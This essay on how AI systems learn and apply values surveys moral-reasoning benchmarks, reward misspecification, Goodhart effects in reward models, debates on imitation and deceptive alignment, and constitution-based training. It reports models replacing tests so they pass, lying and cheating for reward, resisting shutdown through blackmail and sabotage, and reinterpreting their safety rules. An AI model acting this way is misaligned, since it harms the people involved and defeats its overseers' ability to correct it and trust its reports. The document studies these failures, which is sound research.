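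Causal reasoning is also compatible with learning from examples. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) proposes that people learn morality by inferring how much weight others give to different people's interests, then applying these weights to new decisions. A learner who saw someone give up a seat for a stranger could infer that the person cares somewhat about strangers, and predict that they would warn a stranger about toxic gas. To make this prediction, the learner needs to know what the gas does as well as the weights inferred from examples.

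### What language models need to know

Researchers who train language models on verdicts recognise that the verdicts depend on facts. For instance, it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin because the child could get a shock. This is why Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from a model already trained on common-sense questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also designed ETHICS to test whether models connect facts to values. Fire can be pleasant or painful depending on how close it is, and people object to being coughed on because it can make them ill.

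Starting with a common-sense model gives the system access to such facts but does not guarantee that it uses them to reach a verdict. Delphi might instead have learned that descriptions of children and sockets usually receive bad verdicts. We can't tell which from its accuracy on held-out examples, because those examples resemble its training data.

Small changes in wording are more informative. Delphi classified throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude. These sensible distinctions show that its answers depend on more than the word "throwing". But metal objects may often appear in descriptions of injuries, and thrown food in descriptions of bad manners, so a system could get all three right from associations between words, without predicting what any of the objects would do.

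The opposite test keeps the facts fixed and changes the words. The ETHICS-trained model failed this test when it scored a half-empty cup lower than a half-full one. However, the model is from 2020, and people also respond to how a question is framed. The error is evidence that the system was not judging only by the facts, but it does not rule out a causal model that influences some of its other verdicts.

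A better design changes the causal structure while keeping the wording as similar as possible. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* is an early example of this design, and it generates its dilemmas systematically. In *Benchmarking agents*, Moore and Gottlieb recommend it to students learning to test whether a language model qualifies as a moral agent. They also recommend a paper that tests whether a system's moral behaviour is insensitive to cost, and they ask students to check whether each test measures what it is supposed to.

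Even carefully matched stories can differ in wording. Descriptions of harm as a means may use phrases such as "in order to" more often, and descriptions of harm as a side effect may use more phrases such as "as a result". A language model that judges harm as a means more harshly could be responding to these phrases. Researchers can reduce the problem by using the same phrases in both versions and changing only a fact about the situation, such as whether the side track loops back.

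Agreement with people on ordinary moral questions is even less conclusive evidence of causal reasoning. Frontier models usually matched the majority verdict in Machidon and colleagues' test, but the test items could not distinguish causal reasoning from familiarity with similar cases.

### Telling a causal model from memorised verdicts

Researchers could adapt the devaluation test to check this. They could tell a language model that a manufacturer has changed its bleach so that it no longer reacts with ammonia, then ask whether mixing the two is dangerous. A system that derives its verdict from the expected gas should change its answer, while one that has only stored "dangerous" for this pair of products should not. The researchers would have to avoid saying that mixing is now safe, since that would give away the verdict.

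Several other changes would help to separate the two kinds of system:

| Change to the question | If the verdict depends on a causal model | If the system matches familiar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Replace bleach and ammonia with invented liquids and state their effects | The verdict follows the stated effects | The verdict depends on which familiar products the names resemble |
| Describe the same act and results in different words | The verdict stays the same | The verdict may change |
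| Reverse which of two liquids is harmful | The verdicts on the two liquids swap | The verdicts may stay as they were |
| Add a detail that has no effect on the results | The verdict stays the same | The verdict may change if the detail often appears in bad cases |

A single failure would not show that a system has no causal model. The volunteers in the mock-violence experiment knew that the gun could not fire, but still reacted to using it. A language model could also predict that no gas will form but still call the mixture dangerous, because it learned the verdict separately. Researchers should therefore ask for both the prediction and the verdict. If the system predicts the consequences correctly but its verdict does not change, it has some causal information that it is not using to judge.

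Asking the system to explain its verdict is less useful. Cushman describes experiments in which people condemned consensual sex between adult siblings, even though the story ruled out pregnancy and other harm. Many first cited birth defects or family shame, then could not give a reason when told that these would not occur. They had apparently reached the verdict some other way and then looked for harmful outcomes to justify it. A language model trained on human explanations could learn to do the same.

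Passing one test would not be conclusive either, because the system may have seen many stories in which a new fact reverses a verdict. Cushman's account of model-free learning suggests a harder test. A model-free learner has no representation of how its scores are connected, so a change to one fact cannot immediately correct every score that depends on it. If a language model learns that the new bleach does not react with ammonia, it should also accept storing leaky bottles of the two together and using them in the same bucket without rinsing it, provided that combining them poses no other danger. But it should still object to splashing either one in somebody's eyes. A system that had memorised its verdicts would need a new example for each of these cases.

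## Which approach fails worse as systems grow more capable?

A more capable system usually has a more accurate world model, so it should make fewer mistakes like the cleaning robot's false estimate of the risk from mixing bleach and ammonia. But a better world model doesn't correct *misspecification*, the gap between the value function that a system maximises and what its designers meant. If designers leave out something that matters, a more capable system will find more ways to sacrifice it for a higher score.

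Suppose the designers give clean tiles +1 as before but forget to include injuries. Mixing the products now scores 0.95, bleach alone 0.90 and dirty tiles 0. The robot mixes the products, even though its model correctly predicts a 30% chance of injury. A less capable robot that had never considered mixing would have used bleach alone and hurt almost nobody. A more capable one might work out that people make the tiles dirty and lock everyone out of the bathroom. A robot trained to copy ordinary people would be unlikely to do either, because they rarely do.

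Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates this old worry with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. He also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, we need to be sure its purpose is the one we really want.

### How a small error can produce the worst policy

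Van Roy shows that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to the worst possible behaviour. His example has three states. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a cleaning robot waits an average of 98 steps for the bathroom to be free. It spends one step fetching its supplies, for a reward of −1 because it blocks the hallway, and one step cleaning, for a reward of 1,000. Repeating this cycle gives an average reward of (1,000 − 1) / 100 = 9.99 per step.

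Suppose the designers replace the penalty for holding the supplies with a reward of 50, since a robot with its supplies ready is about to do something useful. The full cycle scores (1,000 + 50) / 100 = 10.5 per step, but standing in the hallway with the supplies forever scores 50 per step, so the robot never cleans again. By the designers' real values, it scores −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

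The designers' mistake was to reward a means as if it were an end. Reward functions learned from people can contain the same mistake, because people prefer situations they expect to lead to good outcomes. Van Roy describes an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained a reward function on people's choices between clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In the game, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The policy trained on that reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

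### When a failure becomes a catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in an unintended way, are benign. They ask when the results would be catastrophic, and start by comparing two systems that have no information about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance using two systems. The first acts at random. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. The second is extremely capable and maximises an arbitrary reward function. It would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, which might look nothing like the world we know. A system's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance levels of these two systems.

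Under certain conditions, almost any fixed function of outcomes provably leads to catastrophe if the agent maximising it is capable enough. To avoid this, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. The result applies to functions learned from data as well as to handwritten ones, because a learned function cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data did.

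The proof models a very capable agent as one that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its reward function. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can both prevent catastrophe and produce valuable results. In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Only a competent agent could cause a disaster there, because an agent that changed the code at random would struggle to write a change that anyone accepted.

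*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, proposes a scale for how bad a failure is. The top is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The bottom is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, so that it lacks the benefits of everything they have built. If these were 100 and 0, a robot that broke a vase might lower the value to 99.99, and one that undid half the benefits would lower it to 50. Marklund and colleagues use this bottom rather than the worst possible world because they are concerned with harm caused by indifference rather than malice, as when people cut down a rainforest without intending to harm the animals in it.

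### Goodhart's law and reward models

*Goodhart's law* is the saying that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reward models are an example, because training a system against one favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

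They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the language model's answers from its original ones, and is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence. Roughly, α is the early benefit of optimising and β is how fast the proxy's errors undo it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling would give:

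| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers would therefore give a worse result than choosing from 1,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

They relate their results to four versions of Goodhart's law from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

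- *Regressional:* The proxy score is the true score plus random error, so choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky errors. If the two parts vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of true score on average.
- *Extremal:* Optimisation produces answers unlike the training data. Longer answers may have been better in the data, but very long ones are not.
- *Causal:* Informative answers tend to be long, so the proxy rewards length. Making an answer longer does not make it more informative.
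- *Adversarial:* The system deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Simple regressional errors would reduce the gains but not reverse them, so Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the eventual decline to extremal errors. They did not think their models were capable of adversarial manipulation.

Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, and a larger language model did not make it worse. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems exploit a reward model more, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The experiment also left out the gap between people's ratings and what they really want. Gao and colleagues mention one example, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

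The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fits this decline well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true reward is at most:

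σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is how much the true rewards vary, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. The logarithm grows slowly, so increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

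Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Their proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the data set. A reward model that generalised well could in principle exceed the limit. But the close fit suggests that collecting more comparisons is an inefficient way to make a reward model safe to optimise strongly.

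Evidence from 2025 about models in ordinary use is less systematic. Developers now train many models with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as code that passes tests. A model can sometimes earn this reward by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, reports that models lied and cheated to succeed when bugs in early versions of this training let them. He also cites heavy users who found that newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. These reports cannot establish how common the behaviour is, and developers can fix individual bugs. But a model that knows how to replace a test may well be able to explain what the test was for, so the cheating may have a cause other than ignorance of the developers' purpose.

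### Have language models solved value specification?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that language models have made one part of the problem much easier. He was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky had written about someone who tries to save their mother from a burning building by wishing for her to be further from its centre. A genie could grant this by throwing her out of the building. The wish leaves out her health, just as the robot's value function left out injuries.

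Barnett points out that GPT-4 usually follows the intention behind an instruction and gives sensible answers to ethical questions. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a language model how good any outcome is and use the answers as a value function about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgement. Such a model would give a low score to a description of clean tiles and two people with damaged lungs, even if no one had written a term for injuries.

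He claims that MIRI's researchers expected two separate difficulties, writing down the right value function and getting a system to pursue it, and that the first has turned out to be easier than they thought. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that the researchers expected AI to be unable to understand those values.

The usual reply is that giving a system good values is harder than teaching it to understand them. False beliefs about chemistry lead to bad predictions and failure at many tasks, so almost any training tends to correct them. But a system that is indifferent to injury can predict chemistry just as well as one that wants to prevent injury, so training it to predict well will not improve its preferences. Developers have to instil the right preferences directly, and they can get them wrong in many ways because human values are complex.

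Barnett's side can answer that developers control the training. If developers penalise harmful choices as consistently as wrong answers, training pushes a system to learn good behaviour as strongly as it pushes it to learn facts. Critics reply that a system can earn the same rewards by predicting what its trainers want, whatever its own goal is. Trainers also cannot penalise a mistake that has left them unable to intervene.

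*What Values May an AI Learn?* describes how feedback could teach an AI the wrong preference. Suppose a chatbot learns from human ratings to predict which of its answers will earn a reward. It could learn to favour answers it believes, which would be honest, or answers the user believes. The second rule is about as simple and predicts the ratings better, because users sometimes reward a falsehood they believe or penalise a truth they doubt. A chatbot that learned this rule would agree with a user who wrongly thought that bleach and ammonia were safe to mix. But the example assumes that the chatbot learns which answers to favour from scratch. Current language models start from human text and human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

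Some of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. If it means what people say they value when asked, GPT-4 can already approximate them well. If it means what people would want after much more knowledge and reflection, nobody has a reliable way to check the answers. Barnett thinks the first standard is the fair one, because Yudkowsky's story about the burning building concerns judgements that ordinary people already make.

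A harder problem for Barnett's position is that a value function has to stay accurate when a system searches for outcomes that score highly. Gao and colleagues' proxies had learned from the gold model's judgements and were useful under mild optimisation, but strong optimisation exposed their errors. The 88% agreement with people that Machidon and colleagues measured does not show what would happen if a capable planner used a language model's verdicts as its goal. A language model would probably rate injuries in the bathroom as bad, so it solves the simple case of a forgotten term. But its remaining errors may be in strange cases that nobody would think to test.

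### The case that imitation is safer

A system that imitates people does not search for whatever scores highest. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, and better training should make this less likely.

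Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator could still be dangerous. In most of them, the danger is that some part of the system might develop its own goal and take over.

| Argument | Possible danger | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | To predict people well, part of the system must decide what to think about. It might seize the world's resources to improve its predictions | Its decisions have never visibly affected anything outside the computation, so it would not learn that they could affect the world |
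| Cartesian demon | The system might conclude that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copy harmful "mistakes" that they insert | A simpler explanation accounts for the same data without the beings |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Achieve the goal in the best way" is simpler to learn than "achieve it as a person would" | The best way might involve taking over the world, which looks nothing like the human behaviour in the data |
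| Character destiny | The system might continue a story in which an AI takes over | It would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would work |
| Rational subroutine | Imitating human planning requires an ability to plan, which could produce a plan to take over | Producing a plan is different from carrying it out, and nothing in the system would do the second |
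| Deceptive alignment | A part with its own goal might imitate people during training and act on its goal later | During training this part would only approve the imitation, so further training would probably replace it with something simpler |

Some of the people who proposed these arguments considered them possible rather than likely. The reply to the last argument is less certain than the other replies because it depends partly on the design of the neural network, and Cohen and Hutter say it is not conclusive. They also had to adapt that argument, which was originally about reinforcement learning.

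The main argument for imitation is persuasive for a single system that copies people accurately, but it rules out only the most extreme failure. An imitator could be as cruel or careless as the people it copies. A robot that copied a careless cleaner might fill a bathroom with toxic gas. The argument is also weaker for millions of fast imitators working together, because no comparable group of people has existed to show what they would do. Still, these failures would resemble familiar human ones, whereas a capable system that maximises a faulty value function could do harm on a scale that no person has achieved.

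### What imitation cannot provide

Training a system to imitate people does not specifically train it to outperform them. Marklund and colleagues distinguish functions that score outcomes from those that judge actions directly, and they place imitation in the second group. They argue that the promise of superhuman AI depends on scoring outcomes. Developers could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but they have no examples of people curing every cancer for it to imitate. Developers will therefore have strong reasons to move beyond imitation, even if it is safer.

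Byrnes thinks this move will remove what makes current models safe. He argues that language models get most of their abilities from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict human text. To illustrate, he guesses that a model's chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after training on answers that a program can check, so pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and all the later training by 300.

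Pretraining turns observations of people directly into behaviour. When people in the training text are kind, they usually are not waiting for a chance to betray someone, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either. Human feedback then removes much of the rude or incoherent behaviour. It cannot separate lasting kindness from kindness that would end at the first good opportunity for betrayal, because the two look the same to raters, but pretraining has already made lasting kindness much more common. Rewarding models for succeeding at difficult tasks could change this, because it reinforces whatever behaviour succeeds.

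Byrnes expects future general-purpose AI to work more like a brain, using a world model to plan towards learned rewards rather than imitating text. Such a system would learn facts from watching people without adopting their motives. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing is a way to get ice cream. It would queue only if it already wanted some, and having seen him queue would give it no reason to avoid pushing in if that worked better. Byrnes argues that, by default, it would treat people as one more part of its environment to manipulate.

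Developers might try to prevent this by training a reward model on examples of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes thinks this works for current language models because developers optimise only mildly against the reward model. When they optimise too hard, the language model produces harmless nonsense, such as the same word repeated. A powerful planner would find plans that score highly and also succeed. Its rewards would depend on what people noticed, so it could learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid harm.

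This is a forecast about systems that nobody has built, and it assumes the most capable ones will no longer learn by imitation. If developers keep training systems on human text first, some of the safety of imitation may remain. Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He thinks an AI could care about how it acts as well as about results, as people do, and that researchers may discover how to write a reward function that makes kindness rewarding in itself. He describes that as an unsolved problem.

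### What each side would accept as evidence

Barnett offered in 2023 to bet that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people. Losing the bet would have counted against his view, but his critics already expected AI to understand human values, so a win would not persuade them. They would want evidence of how a capable system behaves when it has good reason to think nobody will find out and a high score requires a bad outcome.

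Byrnes would worry more about language models if developers used reinforcement learning on a scale where it creates new behaviour instead of selecting among patterns learned from text. He would be reassured if developers could make models much more competent this way without making them more willing to deceive people. To be reassured about the brain-like systems he expects, he would need to see a reward function that reliably produces kindness.

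Cohen and Hutter ask anyone who thinks imitators are dangerous to justify every step of the argument. To test their reply about deceptive alignment, researchers could give a model a hidden goal, train it further only to imitate people, and see whether the goal survives. If the reply is right, the goal should fade. Researchers could also test the disagreement about optimisation by repeating Gao and colleagues' comparison with many sizes of language model, including much more capable ones. Marklund and colleagues' argument would gain support if the gold score started to fall earlier, or fell further, as the models became more capable.

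None of these tests would involve a system that could take over, because if it failed, people might be unable to correct it. Both sides therefore have to decide how much the behaviour of weaker systems reveals about stronger ones. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, and that its good behaviour does not prove that smarter systems will be easy to align. But he thinks good behaviour is more likely to generalise naturally, as it would in a person, and he counts GPT-4 as significant evidence. Those who share Byrnes's view give this evidence little weight for systems that do not learn by imitation, because a system that behaved well only until it had the power to do otherwise would pass the same tests.

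## What changes when values are written in words and the system learns to apply them?

Developers can also state values in ordinary language. The cleaning robot's designers could replace the score of −100 for an injury with the instruction "Don't put anyone at needless risk of injury, because a dirty bathroom can wait and damaged lungs may not heal," and then train the robot to act on it.

This combines the two approaches. The designers have stated the value, as they would with an explicit value function. But the sentence contains no number, so the robot can't use it to calculate whether clean tiles are worth a 0.1% risk of injury. The sentence also doesn't define "needless" or "injury". The robot has to learn what these words mean and how they apply to a bathroom, partly from the general text it trained on and partly from examples.

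It also still needs some chemistry, since the sentence doesn't mention bleach or ammonia.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers were combining principles with judgements about cases long before language models existed. Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's design to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. A philosopher would ask a variety of people to judge different moral situations, then look for patterns that reveal the values behind their judgements. Rawls never carried this out, and cognitive scientists began small laboratory versions only about fifty years later. Delphi applies the idea on a much larger scale, but nobody can read the patterns it learned as principles.

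In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed to "work from both ends" to correct prejudices that the judges share. If a principle conflicts with a widely held judgement, either the principle or the judgement may need to change. One keeps adjusting both until they fit together, a state Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*.

For example, the robot's designers might begin with the principle "never expose anyone to any risk". This would rule out cleaning with bleach alone, which almost everyone considers acceptable, so they would probably weaken it to "never expose anyone to needless risk". But if most people in some town thought it acceptable for a cleaner, but not a homeowner, to breathe certain fumes, the designers could keep the principle and reject that judgement.

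This only partly answers the is-ought objection to learned values. Popular approval is no longer enough to justify a verdict, but the principles still get some of their support from the judgements they are supposed to correct.

### Delphi's two hybrids

Jiang and colleagues built two systems that add top-down guidance to Delphi. For the simpler one, Delphi+, they selected 78,131 user questions from the public demo, most of them about gender, race, religion, nationality and other social identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then trained a new model on these corrections and the original data.

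Delphi+ failed to affirm 0.7% of the statements in the human-rights test, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. When the statements were worded with "should have the right", the rates were 0.1% for Delphi+ and 0.2% for Delphi. The method is top-down only in a loose sense, because the researchers chose the topics but crowdworkers supplied the verdicts. It can fill a gap in the data, but it can't correct a prejudice that the new annotators share.

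The other system, DelphiHYBRID, uses written principles directly. They come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people use implicitly, with rules against killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving, among others. Jiang and colleagues implemented ten of his principles. To judge "shooting a bear to save your child", the system goes through four steps:

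1. It splits the sentence into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and uses GPT-3 to write paraphrases such as "defending your child by shooting a bear".
2. It collects verdicts on all these phrases from Delphi, and further verdicts from Gert's principles. To apply the principles, it uses COMET, a language model trained on common-sense knowledge, to infer what probably led to the event and what might follow. A program then counts words in these inferences that relate to each principle. If the event implies protecting life more strongly than it implies killing, for instance, one rule returns "neutral".
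3. It links every pair of verdicts that contradict each other, such as different verdicts on a sentence and its paraphrase.
4. It decides which verdicts to keep, and takes a majority vote among them.

The fourth step is a constraint-solving problem:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. The second sum counts the contradictory pairs in which the system drops at least one verdict. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on parts of the event and the verdicts from Gert's principles have a weight of 1.

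Dropping a verdict lowers the system's score by that verdict's weight and raises it by one point for each contradiction removed. The system will drop Delphi's verdict on the whole event only if that removes more than three contradictions, but it will drop a verdict from a principle if that removes two. So the rule against killing is one piece of evidence among several, and learned verdicts can outweigh it.

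DelphiHYBRID was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of morally charged questions that were difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. In one case, Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, while the hybrid judged it negatively. People can also trace the hybrid's verdicts to the principles and phrases that produced them, which they can't do with Delphi alone. However, Jiang and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on development examples, and the test used annotators' majority verdicts as the right answers. The principles could therefore correct individual errors, but any verdict that differed from the majority's counted as wrong.

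### From a principle to training data

Developers of large language models usually write a document, called a *model spec* or *constitution*, that states in ordinary language how the system should behave and often why. They then use it to produce training data.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published an early version of this approach, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022. A language model used a written principle to criticise and revise its own answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revised answers. They also replaced some human ratings with a model's comparisons between answers. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, from 2024, trains a model to reason explicitly about written safety rules before it answers. In both methods, people write the principles, but the systems write many of the examples that show how to apply them.

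Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, its family of language models, in January 2026. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement that partly explains how the constitution differs from OpenAI's Model Spec. One side prefers clear rules and expects more detailed rules to cover more cases. The other prefers to explain values and cultivate judgement, hoping that a system can then work out what to do when no rule applies. Claude's constitution is closer to the second view.

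### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence about training on reasons. It studies *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI system takes a harmful action during a task to protect itself or its goal. In one fictional test, the system works as an email agent, learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and finds messages about the employee's affair. Models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail in such tests.

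The reasoning in one transcript resembles maximising a misspecified value function. The model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that it could no longer do so if it were shut down, and concluded that it should use the affair as leverage, though it recognised that this could be considered blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the average rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

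The researchers then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario with extra instructions, such as to be honest and to think carefully about the role of AI, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the new set reduced misaligned actions to about 3%. The amount of data does not seem to explain the difference, since the results were similar when they cut each data set to 8,000 transcripts.

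| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The last row is the most interesting because its data are so unlike the test. In the data, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude drafted scenarios based on sections of the constitution, improved the users' messages, answered them, and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section better. The trained model misbehaved 19% of the time without the final rewriting, little better than before training, and 2% of the time without the improvements to the users' messages.

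The quality of the answers mattered far more than the assistant merely doing the right thing. The experiments can't show exactly which feature of the answers was responsible, since an answer that explains its reasons may also be more careful or more detailed. "Reasoning" here means the explanation a user would see, and the training data contained no hidden reasoning.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents before the usual fine-tuning. Some were imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, some of them critical. Others were stories about AI systems that behaved admirably, though none was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

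Their explanation is that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on expectations it learned during pretraining, many of them from science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Stories about good AI may work by changing what the model expects an AI to do.

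A system could also learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution more accurately tended to blackmail less, so the training had apparently done more than teach them the text. But models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model.

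The benefit survived further reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but Kutasov and colleagues used environments designed to make models less harmful. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success at difficult tasks would be a harder test, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

Their results also show that a low score on a known test can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of 0% for Opus 4.5 on the agentic misalignment tests, but acknowledge that this cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

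### Different values from the same examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* starts from the hypothesis that examples of good behaviour do not specify the principle behind them. Li and colleagues propose to supply that principle in words. In a stage called *midtraining*, between pretraining and fine-tuning, they train the model on synthetic documents that discuss its spec. They then fine-tune it on examples.

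In one experiment, researchers wrote two specs that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed them to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. The researchers midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable art, fashion and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The conversations could not have caused this difference, because they were the same for both copies.

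Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They midtrained two more open models on this spec, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations that fitted it. The share of agentic tests in which the models took misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for the newer Qwen3-32B. A method based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, which fine-tuned the models on answers that included reasoning but left out the midtraining, lowered the rates to 48% and 14% respectively.

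Midtraining also reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. But for Qwen3-32B, its advantage over examples with reasoning disappeared with enough of those examples, as the results of both methods approached zero. Midtraining may add less for developers who can afford a lot of reasoning data, though a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

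Li and colleagues used the same method to compare rules with explanations. They wrote three specs based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, split the rules into many narrower ones. The models behaved better in the agentic tests with either longer spec than with the five rules alone.

The explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with more specific rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This supports the view behind Claude's constitution, but it doesn't show that explanations can replace rules, because the spec with explanations also contained the rules.

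### Independent tests

Anthropic has an interest in showing it can make its models safe, and it supplied the models, the training data and most of the tests in *Teaching Claude Why*. Outsiders can't retrain Claude, so they can't repeat the work exactly. Li and colleagues also worked partly at Anthropic, but their results are easier to check because they used open models and released their code.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the main idea of *Teaching Claude Why* on a simple habit. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with boxed final answers, then asked it questions about other subjects, such as what gift to buy. The model boxed its answer 10.3% of the time. When each training answer also included a first-person statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the rate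 rose to 94.5%.

This agrees with Anthropic's finding, but a control experiment complicates the explanation. De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the reason with a neutral sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to non-mathematical questions. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, so the content of the reason mattered, but part of the improvement came from something the researchers could not identify. The "reason" also only stated a policy, without explaining why anyone would want answers in boxes.

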